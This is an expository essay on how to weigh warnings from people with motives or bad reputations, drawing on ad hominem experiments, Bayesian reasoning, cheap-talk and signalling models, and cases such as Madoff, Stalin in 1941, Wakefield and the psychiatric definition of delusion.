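A rival school, led by Frans van Eemeren, judges personal attacks by the rules of discussion. Its members hold that people who want to resolve a disagreement may not stop each other from putting forward a view, and that an ad hominem breaks this rule when its target has only just stated her view. The same remark is legitimate later if somebody has appealed to her authority. In experiments by van Eemeren and his colleagues, summarised by Oaksford and Hahn, participants rated all three variants of the ad hominem as less reasonable than a reply that broke no rule. They rated the abusive variant the least reasonable of the three and the *tu quoque* the most, and judged personal attacks more harshly in scientific discussions than in domestic or political ones.

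People may think a remark unreasonable and still be moved by it, so Oaksford and Hahn instead measured how convinced people were. They varied the reliability of the source, the participants' initial belief, and whether the argument was for or against the conclusion. A Bayesian model of source reliability fitted the answers very well. Breaking the discussion rule made no measurable difference, though they say this result needs more experiments. Bhatia and Oaksford (2015), in *Discounting testimony with the argument ad hominem*, adapted van Eemeren's experiment to measure changes in belief and found people extremely sensitive to whether an attack was relevant evidence. They doubt that jurors can ignore a witness's bad character when a judge tells them to.

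The most direct test is *Because Hitler did it!* (Harris, Hsu and Madsen, 2012), which studied the argument that something must be bad because Hitler favoured it. A Bayesian gives Hitler's approval a likelihood ratio, like a report from any other source. Suppose, to use invented figures, that he favoured 60% of bad policies and 20% of good ones. His approval would then lower the probability that an unknown policy is good from 50% to 25%. If he favoured the same share of good and bad transport policies, his approval of a railway would not change the probability that the railway is good.

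Harris and colleagues ran three experiments. In the first two they took each of these probabilities from the participants' own estimates, and in the third they told participants the frequencies. They then used Bayes' theorem to calculate how convincing the argument should be and compared the result with the participants' ratings. The two matched well, even though the researchers had no free parameters to adjust. This shows that people combine their beliefs about a source sensibly, but not that those beliefs are accurate. In the first two experiments, a participant with a very unfair opinion of the source could still have matched the prediction.

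The experiments in *The effect of ad hominem attacks on the evaluation of claims promoted by scientists* more closely resemble a disputed warning. Participants read scientific claims along with criticisms of the research or the researcher. Accusing the scientist of a conflict of interest or past misconduct lowered belief in the claim as much as saying that the study was flawed. The researchers had not expected this, but it happened again in a second sample more representative of the US population. When participants were told that the study was flawed, adding an accusation of misconduct did not lower their belief further.

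Screening off predicts that last result, because a reader who knows that the study is bad no longer needs a clue that it might be. The equal effect of the personal attacks is more worrying, because a conflict of interest only raises the chance of a flaw and should normally do less damage than a flaw that somebody has found. If the town reacts as these participants did, the operator can do as much harm to the warning by mentioning the repair contract as by finding a mistake in the readings, and mentioning the contract is much easier.

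### The argument may itself be flawed

A listener who has gone through an argument and found nothing wrong with it may have missed something, and so may its author. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, show how to allow for this. A report that calculates the probability of a catastrophe gives that probability on the assumption that its own argument is sound. The listener wants the probability without the assumption:

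P(X) = P(X | sound) × P(sound) + P(X | not sound) × P(not sound)

Suppose a safety report estimates the probability of X, the catastrophe, at one in a billion. The report looks solid, so the listener thinks there is only a one-in-a-thousand chance that it contains a serious flaw. Even if it does, he thinks the catastrophe has only a one-in-a-thousand chance of happening. The first term is then about one in a billion, and the second is one in a thousand times one in a thousand, or one in a million. The total is just over one in a million, about a thousand times the report's figure, and nearly all of it comes from the possibility that the report is flawed.

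The chance that the report's argument is flawed is probably higher than one in a thousand. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract 1 to 10 papers in every 1,000 if all journals received the scrutiny that the top ones do, and many flawed papers are never retracted. An argument can fail in its theory, its model or its arithmetic. For example, in 1954 American weapons designers predicted that the Castle Bravo hydrogen bomb would yield 4 to 8 megatons. It yielded 15 because their model left out a reaction involving one form of lithium, and the fallout killed a Japanese fisherman.

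Their main test case is the fear that particle colliders could destroy the Earth. One safety analysis for a collider at Brookhaven National Laboratory, in New York State, put the risk of one such disaster below two in a billion per year. The argument had about 30 steps. If each had a one-in-10,000 chance of error, the chance of an error somewhere in the argument would be about 0.3%, vastly more than the risk it reported. The argument did have a flaw. It took the survival of planets and stars as evidence of safety, although anyone able to observe this must live on a planet that has survived. Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom noticed the flaw after the collider had been running for five years. Correcting it did not reveal a danger, since their new estimate was below one in a trillion per year, but the experts hadn't known that while they were relying on the argument.

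Very small probabilities deserve particular suspicion. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that the physicist Michelangelo Mangano mentioned probabilities below 10⁻⁴⁰ when discussing a black-hole disaster at the Large Hadron Collider near Geneva. Any human argument is more likely than that to be wrong, so the figure can only be the probability of a disaster assuming the physics is right.

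Ord and colleagues point out that the formula also lowers confident warners' estimates. Suppose the engineer's argument, if sound, makes a fault 90% likely, and the council thinks there is a 40% chance that the argument is flawed. If it is flawed, the council returns to its prior of 2%. The council's overall probability of a fault is therefore 0.9 × 0.6 + 0.02 × 0.4, or about 55%.

Facts about the person matter again here because they affect the chance of a flaw. Ord and colleagues expect that wanting a particular answer biases modelling, both for advocates hoping to find safety and for protesters hoping to find danger. If the engineer's poor sleep leads the council to raise its estimate of the chance of a flaw from 40% to 50%, the probability of a fault falls from 55% to 46%. If an independent engineer then repeats the analysis and gets the same result, the council might lower that estimate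 to 10%. The probability of a fault would then rise to 81%, and the first engineer's sleep would hardly matter.

Some critics say that this reasoning would forbid everything, even dropping a pencil, since nobody can prove that doing so won't end the world. Ord and colleagues reply that, where no plausible mechanism exists, not dropping the pencil is just as likely to end it, so the two risks cancel out. They also apply the formula to their own paper, concluding that even someone who is 90% sure the paper is wrong should raise the report's estimate from one in a billion to about one in ten million.

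### Grading the source and the report separately

Intelligence services have long tried to judge a source separately from the information it provides. In the system that NATO countries use, often called the Admiralty code, an officer gives each report a letter for the source and a number for the information. The letters run from A (completely reliable) to E (unreliable), and the numbers run from 1 (confirmed by other sources) to 5 (improbable). F and 6 mean that the officer cannot judge. A habitual liar's report would get E1 if three other sources confirmed it, and a trusted agent's report would get A5 if it contradicted everything else on file.

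In practice, officers seldom use such combinations. Baker, McKendry and Mace studied US Army ratings in the 1960s and found that the two grades tended to rise and fall together, so that B went with 2 and C with 3. This is partly to be expected, because reliable sources do send more accurate reports. But an officer who gives a report a 2 because it came from a B source has recorded one judgement twice, and readers of the file will think he made two. When Michael Samet asked army officers in the 1970s how likely graded reports were to be true, the number influenced their answers more than the letter did. Giving the number more weight makes sense only if the officer who assigned it checked the report separately instead of copying the letter.

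The council could use the same system. If a stranger with no record brought readings that another engineer had confirmed, the rating would be F1, and the stranger's lack of a record would be no reason to ignore the confirmed readings.

### A passage by Theodore Kaczynski

Few authors have a worse letter grade for reliability than Theodore Kaczynski, the American mathematician known as the Unabomber. His homemade bombs killed three people and injured 23 others between 1978 and 1995. He meant the attacks to further a revolution against industrial society, and in 1995 he got newspapers to print his long manifesto by offering to stop bombing.

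Bill Joy, a co-founder of the computer company Sun Microsystems, came across part of the manifesto in a book by the inventor Ray Kurzweil, who quoted it without naming the author until the next page. Joy wrote in *Why the Future Doesn't Need Us*, a 2000 essay in *Wired* magazine, that the passage had troubled him before he knew who wrote it. He began handing the book to friends and watching their reactions as they turned the page and saw the author's name. Joy called Kaczynski's actions murderous and criminally insane. One of the bombs had badly injured a friend of his, and he thought he could have been a target himself. He still saw some merit in the reasoning and felt he had to answer it.

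In the passage, Kaczynski supposes that computer scientists build machines that can do everything better than people can. People then either let the machines make all the decisions or keep control. In the first case, he argues, people would drift into depending on the machines so completely that turning them off would be suicide. In the second, a tiny elite would control the large systems and would no longer need anyone else's work.

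Kaczynski reports no observations here, so readers can judge his reasoning without relying on his honesty. A court-appointed psychiatrist gave him a provisional diagnosis of paranoid schizophrenia in 1998, which he rejected and others have disputed. Even if it was correct, the diagnosis doesn't settle whether machines that do everything better than people would lead to the kind of dependence he describes.

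His history does give a reader cause to look for what he left out, since he was arguing for a revolution and had a strong motive to make the alternatives look hopeless. He assumes that if people keep control of the machines, only a small elite will hold it, and he doesn't consider how laws or elections might spread that control more widely. A reader can see this gap without knowing who wrote the passage, and it would be just as serious if Kurzweil had written it.

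Joy's reaction is weaker evidence for the argument than it may seem. He knew a great deal about computers, but much of the passage is about politics and human dependence, and on those subjects he was closer to Alexander reading Velikovsky. However, the author's name could not have influenced his first judgement of the reasoning, because he didn't yet know it. Most people now know who wrote the passage before they read it.

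## What a motive shows about a warning

A reader can judge Kaczynski's passage without trusting him, but councillors who can't follow the engineer's readings have to rely on her word, so the repair contract matters to them. An interest of this kind can distort what a warner believes, or only what she says. An engineer who needs the work may mistake a harmless damp patch for seepage, or she may know it is harmless and report a fault anyway.

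### Distorted beliefs and distorted reports

The psychologists Alice Eagly, Wendy Wood and Shelly Chaiken called the first effect a *knowledge bias* and the second a *reporting bias*. *Generality of the causal inference mediation of opinion change* (Wood, 1978) describes their experiment on both. Participants read about a small town whose main company had to change how it disposed of its waste. Changing quickly could put the company in financial trouble, while changing gradually could permanently pollute a river. The researchers described the dispute so that participants started out neutral. Participants then read a campaign speech in which a lawyer running for mayor took the environmental side.

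The researchers varied the lawyer's past and his audience. He had ties either to environmental groups or to industry, and he spoke either to company workers or to environmentalists and businessmen who depended on tourism. When the speech matched his past, participants thought he was sincere but biased in how he saw the facts. When it matched what his audience wanted to hear, they thought he was insincere. In both cases he was less persuasive than when he said something they hadn't expected.

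The council should distinguish knowledge bias from reporting bias because they call for different checks. Of the engineer's ten false alarms at 100 sound dams, six were honest mistakes and four were lies. A knowledge bias would increase the number of honest mistakes, while a reporting bias would increase the number of lies. Threatening to prosecute her for fraud might stop her from inventing faults, but it would not prevent honest mistakes.

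Babcock, Loewenstein and colleagues (1995), in *Biased Judgments of Fairness in Bargaining*, showed that an interest can distort belief even when people have a reason to be accurate. Students took the side of the plaintiff or the defendant in a lawsuit over a motorcycle accident. They all read the same case file and predicted the judge's award, with a bonus for accuracy. When students knew their side before reading the file, the plaintiffs' predictions averaged about $18,600 more than the defendants'. When they learned it only afterwards, the gap was about $6,900. Much of the bias therefore came from how they read the evidence. If the engineer took her readings before she knew that her firm could bid for the repairs, the contract is less likely to have distorted what she saw.

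### Speaking against one's own interest

If a motive to warn makes a warning weaker evidence, a motive to keep quiet should make it stronger. The best-known experiment on this is Walster, Aronson and Abrahams's *On Increasing the Persuasiveness of a Low Prestige Communicator* (1966). Rozenberg Quarterly's *Being Human* cites it for the finding that a criminal was very persuasive when he argued for stronger law enforcement. Participants read an interview in which either a convict or a prosecutor argued for giving the courts more power or less. The convict did about as well as the prosecutor when he argued for stronger courts, but had little success when he argued for weaker ones.

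Wood lists several other experiments in which speakers who defied expectations seemed more honest and persuaded more people, but she notes that the effect did not always appear. In one experiment, a speaker who said what people expected of him lost a little credibility but persuaded them as well as a speaker they knew nothing about. In a later experiment on political argument, speakers who argued against their own interest were no more persuasive than neutral ones, though both were more persuasive than speakers with something to gain. Arguing against one's own interest may therefore only restore the trust a speaker would have had with no stake in the matter.

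Wood also points out that the effect assumes listeners can think of no reason for a reluctant speaker to say such a thing except that it is true. If they strongly disagree with him, they may look for another reason. Suppose one of the dam operator's employees risks his job to report the fault. The council might trust him more than the engineer until it learns that the operator has just refused him a promotion.

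An employee like this also acts against a group he belongs to, and listeners treat that differently from a personal sacrifice. In *Individual Versus Group Interest Violation*, Petty, Fleming and colleagues (2001) gave 66 White students at Ohio State University the opening of an essay by a Black student about who should receive a scholarship. In some versions he argued for himself or for another finalist, and in others for minority students or for the children of alumni, a group he did not belong to. Participants trusted him more when he gave up his own claim, but not when he argued against his group's interest, although that position surprised them. The researchers suggest that people may see such a speaker as disloyal as well as unselfish. The study was small and did not involve danger, but it gives some reason to expect that insiders who warn about their own company or profession are trusted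 less than they deserve.

In a second experiment, the surprise of hearing a speaker go against his group led participants to examine his arguments more carefully. Going against a purely personal interest can have the opposite effect. Petty and colleagues describe earlier work by Priester and Petty, in which people who trusted a speaker for arguing against his own interest paid less attention to the strength of his arguments. The effect was clearest among people who don't much enjoy thinking. A listener impressed by a warner's honesty may therefore stop checking the warning for honest mistakes.

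### Cheap talk

Economists call a statement *cheap talk* when the speaker loses nothing by making it and the listener can't check it. Crawford and Sobel (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, worked out how much such a statement can convey when speaker and listener want different things. In their model, both know how far their interests differ, but only the speaker knows the truth.

Suppose the damage to the dam's foundation is somewhere between 0 and 100, with every value equally likely, and only the engineer knows the value. The council wants to lower the water by the same number of units as the damage. The engineer always wants it lowered by a few units more, and this extra amount, *b*, is her bias. Each side's loss is the square of the difference between how far the council lowers the water and how far that side wanted it lowered.

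If b is zero, she can report the exact damage and the council can believe her. If b is 10, the council can't rely on her to report the exact damage. When the damage is 40, she wants the water lowered by 50, so she will report 50 if the council believes her. If the council learns to subtract 10, she will report 60, and she has a reason to add more however much it subtracts.

She can still truthfully say whether the damage is minor or serious, provided the boundary between the two is in the right place. Let the boundary be x. If she says "minor", the council lowers the water by x/2, the middle of the range from 0 to x. If she says "serious", it lowers it by (x + 100)/2. She has no reason to lie if, when the damage is exactly x, the amount she wants is equally far from both responses:

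(x + b) − x/2 = (x + 100)/2 − (x + b)

This gives x = 50 − 2b, or 30 when b is 10. At a damage of 30 she wants a response of 40, and the council's responses would be 15 and 65, each 25 away. She prefers 15 when the damage is below 30 and 65 when it is above, so in both cases she does best by telling the truth.

A smaller bias allows more categories. Crawford and Sobel show that in this case n categories are possible only if 2n(n − 1)b is less than 100, and that each category is 4b wider than the one below it. The last column below gives the council's typical error, the root-mean-square difference between the damage and the council's response.

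| Engineer's bias | Categories | What they tell the council | Typical error |
|---|---|---|---|
| **0** | Unlimited | The exact damage | 0 |
| **2** | 5 | 0–4, 4–16, 16–36, 36–64, 64–100 | 8 |
| **5** | 3 | 0–13, 13–47, 47–100 | 13 |
| **10** | 2 | 0–30, 30–100 | 18 |
| **20** | 2 | 0–10, 10–100 | 25 |
| **25 or more** | 1 | Nothing | 29 |

At a bias of 25, the "minor" category disappears. The engineer would call any damage serious, so the council learns nothing from her warning. In the earlier formula, her false-alarm rate now equals her hit rate. With a smaller bias, her warning is still useful, but the council should ignore its fine detail. It can also learn more from her reassurances than from her alarms, because someone who wants the water lowered has little reason to call damage minor when it isn't.

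The table shows the most that cheap talk can convey. Another outcome is always possible, in which the council ignores the engineer and she therefore has no reason to choose her words carefully. *Overcommunication in Strategic Information Transmission Games* (Cai and Wang, 2006) reports laboratory tests of a version of this game. Speakers conveyed less as interests diverged, as the model predicts, but they told the truth more often and listeners trusted them more than it predicts.

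A council rarely knows how biased an engineer is, and its suspicion can change what honest engineers say. In *Political Correctness* (2001), the economist Stephen Morris models an adviser who wants what the listener wants but whom the listener might mistake for a biased one. If biased advisers usually recommend one course, an honest adviser may avoid recommending it even when it is right, so that the listener will still trust her next time. An honest engineer who expects the council to think she is after a contract might likewise say nothing about a small leak, which would lower her hit rate.

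### Sacrifices and proof

The engineer can go beyond cheap talk by backing her statement with a *costly signal*, an act that would not be worthwhile for someone who didn't believe the statement. Michael Spence introduced the idea to economics in *Job Market Signaling* (1973). He argued that a degree can show employers that an applicant is able, even if the course taught the applicant nothing, as long as less able people would find the degree harder to get.

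Suppose the engineer earns $50,000 for emergency work as soon as the council acts on her warning, and offers to pay the town $100,000 if the summer inspection finds no fault. If she thinks a fault is 80% likely, she expects to pay $20,000 and gain $30,000 overall. If she secretly thinks it is only 10% likely, she expects to pay $90,000 and lose $40,000 overall. With this offer in place, she expects to profit from the warning only if she thinks a fault is more likely than not.

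But an engineer who sincerely mistakes damp for seepage will make the same offer just as readily. The offer can eliminate the four invented faults in every 100 sound dams, but not the six honest mistakes. If it doesn't deter her from reporting real faults, her false-alarm rate falls from 10% to 6%, and the probability of a fault after her warning rises from 14% to about 21%. Doubling the sum wouldn't raise that probability further, because the remaining false alarms are all honest mistakes. A listener still needs other evidence of her competence, since a sacrifice supports only her sincerity.

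The size of a sacrifice can also mislead. If an engineer loses her job over a warning but never expected to, the loss shows little about her sincerity. A warner may also gain something that an outsider overlooks, such as fame or the loyalty of a political movement. How much a sacrifice shows about her sincerity depends on what she expected to lose, compared with what she expected to gain, when she decided to speak.

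A speaker whose motives are in doubt can also disclose something the listener can check. Paul Milgrom's *Good News and Bad News* (1981) showed that this can reveal the truth even when the speaker wants to hide it. Suppose a dam's operator has a certified inspection that grades the foundation from 1 (bad) to 5 (good), and can withhold it but can't forge it. If the council took silence to mean an average dam, graded 3, an operator with a 4 or a 5 would publish. Silence would then mean a grade of 1, 2 or 3, with an average of 2, so an operator with a 3 would publish too. That leaves 1 and 2, and an operator with a 2 would publish to avoid being taken for a 1. Only an operator with a 1 gains nothing by publishing, so the council can infer that grade from silence.

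Jin, Luca and Martin tested this in the laboratory in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (2021), using secret numbers from 1 to 5. Speakers often withheld low numbers, and listeners who heard nothing guessed too high. People are apparently not suspicious enough of silence. The argument also depends on the listener knowing that the speaker has the evidence. If a dam operator may never have inspected the foundation, he can hide a bad result by saying nothing, because his silence could also mean that there was no inspection.

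### Informants who are paid

Under the American False Claims Act, a person who exposes fraud against the government can sue on its behalf and keep a share of the money recovered, which can be a great deal. If rewards mainly attracted liars, these informants would be nearly useless.

*Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2010) traced how 216 alleged frauds at large American companies came to light between 1996 and 2004. Employees exposed about 17% of them, more than auditors or the financial markets regulator, the Securities and Exchange Commission. They exposed 41% of the frauds in health care, where informants can often claim a reward because the government pays many of the bills, and 14% in other industries. The difference suggests that money leads people who know about a fraud to report it, which raises the share of real frauds that draw a warning.

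These figures come from cases that had already survived some scrutiny, so they can't show how many false accusations the rewards produced. The researchers looked for signs that stronger incentives led to more frivolous lawsuits and found none. In *Cash-for-Information Whistleblower Programs*, Dey, Heese and Pérez-Cavazos (2021) studied changes in the financial incentives to sue under the False Claims Act. Stronger incentives led to more lawsuits and to a larger share that the government joined or that ended in a settlement. If the extra lawsuits had mostly been baseless, that share should have fallen.

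*Whistleblowers and Outcomes of Financial Misrepresentation Enforcement Actions* (Call, Martin and colleagues, 2018) compared cases of false accounting with and without a whistleblower. When a whistleblower was involved, regulators began proceedings sooner, penalties were larger and guilty executives served longer prison sentences. Whistleblowers may have strengthened enforcement, or they may just be more likely to report serious frauds, but either way the frauds they reported were real.

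A reward doesn't make every informant worth hearing. The SEC pays informants between 10% and 30% of what it collects in large cases. Its whistleblower office reported receiving about 25,000 tips in the 2024 financial year, more than 14,000 of them from two people. It paid awards to 47 people that year. The SEC can tolerate so many useless tips because it pays only for information that leads to a successful case and can investigate before it acts. Informants who invent a fraud can expect to earn nothing and may face prosecution. The dam engineer's contract gives her a much worse incentive if it pays her firm whether or not the fault is real.

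Most employees who report fraud have strong reasons not to, so considering only the reward gives an incomplete picture of their motives. Dyck and colleagues found that 82% of the employees whose names became known were fired, resigned under pressure or had their duties significantly changed.

### Why disclosing a motive doesn't fix the problem

A council could require the engineer to declare her interest and leave each councillor to adjust for it. Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005), in *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, found that such disclosure can make matters worse. Participants estimated the value of a jar of coins seen briefly from a distance, with suggestions from advisers who had examined it more closely. Some advisers earned more when the estimate was accurate. Others earned more when it was high, and the researchers told only some of the estimators about this incentive.

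| | Average suggestion | Average estimate |
|---|---|---|
| **Adviser paid for accuracy** | $16.48 | $14.21 |
| **Adviser paid for high estimates, not disclosed** | $20.16 | $16.81 |
| **Adviser paid for high estimates, disclosed** | $24.16 | $18.14 |

Disclosure led advisers to exaggerate by another $4. Estimators discounted the advice more heavily once they knew about the conflict, but not enough to offset the added exaggeration, so their estimates still rose by $1.33. The researchers suggest that advisers exaggerated partly to offset the discount they expected, as in Crawford and Sobel's model, and partly because disclosure made them feel freer to mislead people who had received fair notice.

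People in this experiment made too little allowance for a conflict of interest, whereas the readers of scientific claims described earlier gave an alleged conflict as much weight as an actual flaw in the research. Knowing that a motive exists evidently doesn't tell people how much it has distorted a statement, and the estimators would have done better to view the jar up close.

### Harry Markopolos and Bernard Madoff

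Between 2000 and 2005, Harry Markopolos, a derivatives specialist, sent the SEC three versions of a complaint about the investment manager Bernard Madoff. His employer had asked him to design a product to compete with Madoff's, and he had concluded that Madoff's claimed method could not produce such steady returns. In December 2008, Madoff confessed to running a Ponzi scheme, a fraud that pays earlier investors with money from later ones. Madoff's clients' account statements showed about $65 billion that did not exist.

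*Investigation of Failure of the SEC to Uncover Bernard Madoff's Ponzi Scheme* (SEC Office of Inspector General, 2009) describes how the agency handled the complaints about Madoff. Staff quickly became sceptical of Markopolos, who was neither an investor with Madoff nor an insider. One view among staff was that he was a competitor who couldn't match Madoff's returns and wanted a bounty.

Markopolos had a financial interest in his warning, but there is good reason in his 2005 complaint to think that it had not shaped his conclusion. He wrote that Madoff might be trading ahead of his customers' orders, which would count as insider trading and could earn Markopolos a reward, or might be running the world's largest Ponzi scheme, for which the SEC had no power to pay him anything. He called the first unlikely and the second highly likely, whereas someone inventing an accusation for the reward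 would have ranked them the other way round.

His evidence was also unusually easy to check. For example, he pointed out that Madoff's stated strategy would have needed more options (contracts to buy or sell at a fixed price) than existed in the market. According to the Inspector General, Madoff gave investigators the number of his account at the central depository that holds American shares, and expected that one call there would expose him. The investigators never followed this up properly. The suspicion about the reward was most harmful because it made a simple check seem less worth doing.

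In 2019 Markopolos, who had been right about Madoff, accused General Electric of hiding $38 billion in losses. He disclosed that he would share the profits of a hedge fund that was betting against the company's shares. GE denied the accusation and called his report market manipulation. In 2020 it paid $200 million to settle SEC charges that it had misled investors about its power and insurance businesses, without admitting or denying the charges. He had criticised both businesses, but the problems fell far short of the collapse he had suggested. He had much more to gain from this warning than from the one about Madoff, so investors had reason to rely less on his word and more on the accounts.

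### Stalin and the British warnings

In April 1941 Winston Churchill, the British prime minister, sent Joseph Stalin a message about German tank divisions moving towards the Soviet border. Britain was fighting Germany almost alone and badly wanted the Soviet Union to join the war. Stalin suspected a provocation, but Germany invaded on 22 June.

Stalin's suspicion of the motive was reasonable. Suppose Britain was 95% likely to warn him if an attack was coming and 80% likely to warn him even if it was not. The likelihood ratio is then about 1.2, so if he already gave an invasion a 30% chance, the warning should have raised his estimate only to about 34%. But it should not have lowered his estimate, because Britain was at least as likely to warn him if an attack was coming as if it was not.

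Churchill couldn't give Stalin much to check. His information came from decoded German messages, and to protect that secret he wrote, "I have sure information from a trusted agent". In the same month, the British ambassador, Stafford Cripps, hinted that Britain might be tempted to make peace with Germany if the war dragged on. In *Grand Delusion* (1999), the historian Gabriel Gorodetsky describes how this remark, and the flight of Hitler's deputy Rudolf Hess to Scotland in May, fed Stalin's fear that the British were manoeuvring against him.

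Stalin's larger mistake was to also suspect people who did not share Britain's interest. Richard Sorge, a Soviet spy in Tokyo, warned of an attack. So did Harro Schulze-Boysen, a German air force officer who was risking his life to help the Soviet Union. Days before the invasion, Stalin wrote an obscenity on one of Schulze-Boysen's reports and called him a disinformer. The British warning alone was weak evidence, but the reports from Berlin and Tokyo, in which Britain played no part, were much stronger together, even though each had weaknesses.

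Stalin had better reasons for doubt than Britain's motive. Several predicted dates for the attack had already passed, and Germany was spreading false explanations for its troop movements. Both were reasons to be unsure about the timing, but much weaker reasons to keep his border forces from preparing, since his own side could see the troop movements.

### Andrew Wakefield and the MMR vaccine

In February 1998 the British doctor Andrew Wakefield and 12 co-authors published a paper in *The Lancet* about 12 children with bowel disease and developmental disorders. The parents of most of the children linked the onset to the combined vaccine for measles, mumps and rubella (MMR). The researchers wrote that they had not proved a connection, but at a press conference Wakefield called for separate vaccines in place of MMR. In England, the share of two-year-olds who had received MMR fell from about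 92% in the mid-1990s to about 80% in 2003–04.

In 2004 the journalist Brian Deer reported that a lawyer preparing a case against the vaccine's manufacturers had hired Wakefield, and that public legal-aid money had supported his research. Deer later found that Wakefield had received more than £435,000 for his work on the litigation. None of this appeared in the paper. In 2010 the General Medical Council, which regulates British doctors, found Wakefield guilty of serious professional misconduct, including dishonesty, and struck him off. *The Lancet* retracted the paper. Wakefield has denied wrongdoing.

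The funding matters because it led investigators to look at how the children had been recruited. Readers had taken the 12 children for a run of ordinary hospital referrals. Some had in fact come through campaigners and families connected with the lawsuit, so their parents' suspicion of the vaccine was part of the reason they were in the study. Leaving this out was like the engineer showing the council three high readings without saying how many gauges she installed. The General Medical Council's findings about the referrals would have undermined the paper even if Wakefield had received no money.

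Studies of large populations, rather than the funding or the misconduct, show that the vaccine doesn't cause autism. Hviid, Hansen and colleagues (2019), in *Measles, Mumps, Rubella Vaccination and Autism*, followed 657,461 Danish children and found that the vaccinated ones had an autism rate about 7% lower than the others, a difference small enough to be due to chance. A Danish study of more than half a million children had reached the same conclusion in 2002, two years before Deer's first report. A parent who knew of that evidence would have had good reason to reject the warning without knowing anything about Wakefield's motives.

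### What the motive contributed in each case

Three famous cases can't show how often warners with something to gain are right, but they show that finding a motive isn't enough to judge a warning. Markopolos and Wakefield both stood to gain from an accusation, but their evidence looked different to someone who examined it. The SEC's staff were suspicious of Markopolos because of a reward that could not have been paid for the fraud he thought most likely.

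A motive shows the direction in which a statement is likely to be wrong and where to look for the error. How wrong it is likely to be depends on how much the warner would gain from a false alarm, how easily someone could expose it, and how much exposure would harm her. Anyone who treats the motive as evidence that there is no danger has to show that the warner would be more likely to speak if there were no danger than if there were, and hardly anyone who accuses a warner of self-interest tries to show this.

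### The motives of people who dismiss warnings

The dam's operator loses a winter's income if the council lowers the water. The council can estimate the value of his reassurance as evidence in the same way. Suppose he would deny a fault at 98 of 100 sound dams and at 90 of 100 faulty ones. Because he would probably deny a fault in either case, his denial is only about 1.09 times as likely if the dam is sound, and it lowers the probability of a fault only from 14% to about 13%.

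Some warners have reasons both to give a warning and to withhold it. A company that warns about its own product, as AI developers do, may gain attention but lose sales or invite regulation, so a listener has to work out which effect the company expected to be larger.

In *Why Review Articles on the Health Effects of Passive Smoking Reach Different Conclusions*, Barnes and Bero (1998) examined 106 reviews of whether other people's tobacco smoke is harmful. Of the 31 reviews whose authors had ties to the tobacco industry, 29 (94%) concluded that it was not. Only 10 of the other 75 (13%) did. Passive smoking is harmful, so these conclusions were false reassurance. People can have a motive to reassure, and a reader who was suspicious only of those raising the alarm would have trusted the wrong reviews.

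The person who hears the warning can create such motives too. Filipp Golikov, who ran Soviet military intelligence in 1941, knew that Stalin did not expect a German attack that spring and had removed the previous head of the agency. In March he sent Stalin a detailed report on German preparations, but concluded that documents pointing to war that spring were probably British or even German disinformation. Golikov would have been afraid to send any other conclusion, so Stalin had less reason to believe this one than he thought.

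## Judging a warner's state of mind from outside

Historians have to infer Golikov's fear of Stalin from his circumstances. The dam's operator makes the same kind of inference when he says the engineer is fixated on the dam, and he could go further and call her deluded. That would sound like a medical finding, so the council needs to know what psychiatrists mean by "deluded" and how well anyone can apply the term from outside.

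### What a delusion is

The American Psychiatric Association's diagnostic manual, the DSM-5 (2013), defines delusions in two ways, both quoted in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science. The glossary defines a delusion as "a false belief based on incorrect inference about external reality" that the person holds firmly despite obvious proof to the contrary and despite what almost everyone else believes. This definition excludes beliefs that are ordinary in the person's culture, such as articles of religious faith. The chapter on psychotic disorders describes delusions as "fixed beliefs that are not amenable to change in light of conflicting evidence", which doesn't require them to be false.

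Some philosophers think the glossary is wrong to require falsehood. Suppose the engineer decides that the dam is leaking because the number plates of passing lorries spell out a message to her, and no argument can move her. If the dam happens to be leaking, her belief is true, but she formed it and clings to it as people do with delusions. As early as 1913, the psychiatrist Karl Jaspers called it superficial and wrong to define delusions simply as false beliefs that nobody can correct. It is far more common for a belief to be false without being a delusion, as when a healthy engineer trusts a faulty gauge.

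If the council knew that the engineer had based her claim of a fault on number plates, her warning would be worthless as evidence and the council would return to its prior of 2%.

Usually the council knows much less than that. Under the glossary definition, nobody can call her belief a delusion without knowing that it is false, and nobody can inspect the foundation before summer. A councillor who calls her deluded because foundation faults are rare is assuming that the dam is sound, which is the point in dispute. Johns Hopkins Guides' *Delusions* advises clinicians to think carefully before classifying a belief as a delusion when nobody can know the truth with reasonable certainty. Its examples are cultural and religious beliefs, but an uninspected foundation raises the same difficulty.

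The rest of the glossary definition doesn't help much either. Anyone who notices a danger early believes something that almost everyone else does not. If the engineer convinced enough of her neighbours, the exemption for shared beliefs might cover her, even though the foundation would be no different. Critics cited by the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science object that this exemption has no theoretical basis and rules out group delusions.

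*On the fixed nature of delusions*, a review of the research, divides the fixedness of a belief into conviction, incorrigibility, persistence and stability. The councillors can see that the engineer is certain and has been saying the same thing for months, but the same would be true of anyone who had found a real leak and got no answer. They would learn more by testing for incorrigibility, which would mean showing her evidence against the fault and seeing how she responded.

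Delusions also rarely explain a false warning. Palo Alto University's *What is Delusional Disorder?* cites an estimate that about 0.2% of people have delusional disorder, in which delusions are the main symptom. With the hit rate and false-alarm rate assumed earlier, 10,000 engineers inspecting one dam each would give 160 true warnings and 980 false ones. About 20 of the engineers would have the disorder. Even if all 20 had delusions about their own dams, they would account for fewer than 2% of the warnings. Other illnesses also cause delusions, and the share would be higher among people whose stories are bizarre. But when a sober professional reports an ordinary kind of fault and turns out to be wrong, an honest mistake is a much more likely reason.

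### The Martha Mitchell effect

Clinicians sometimes mistake a true but improbable report for a delusion. The psychologist Brendan Maher named this the *Martha Mitchell effect* in 1988. *Beliefs about Delusions* (Bell, Halligan and Ellis, 2003) attributes it to clinicians who fail to check, or cannot check, whether the events took place. Typical reports involve police surveillance, pursuit by organised criminals or an unfaithful spouse. All of these happen to some people, but a busy clinician may judge the report by how unlikely it sounds.

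Martha Mitchell was married to John Mitchell, President Richard Nixon's former attorney general, who was running Nixon's 1972 re-election campaign. On 17 June 1972, police in Washington arrested five men inside the Democratic Party's offices in the Watergate building. Martha Mitchell, who was in California at the time, knew one of them, James McCord, the campaign's security co-ordinator. She later said that a security guard had torn the telephone from the wall while she was talking to a reporter and kept her in her hotel for days, and that a doctor had sedated her by force. She went on telling journalists that Nixon's circle was involved in wrongdoing, and Nixon's aides told them that she was a drinker and unwell.

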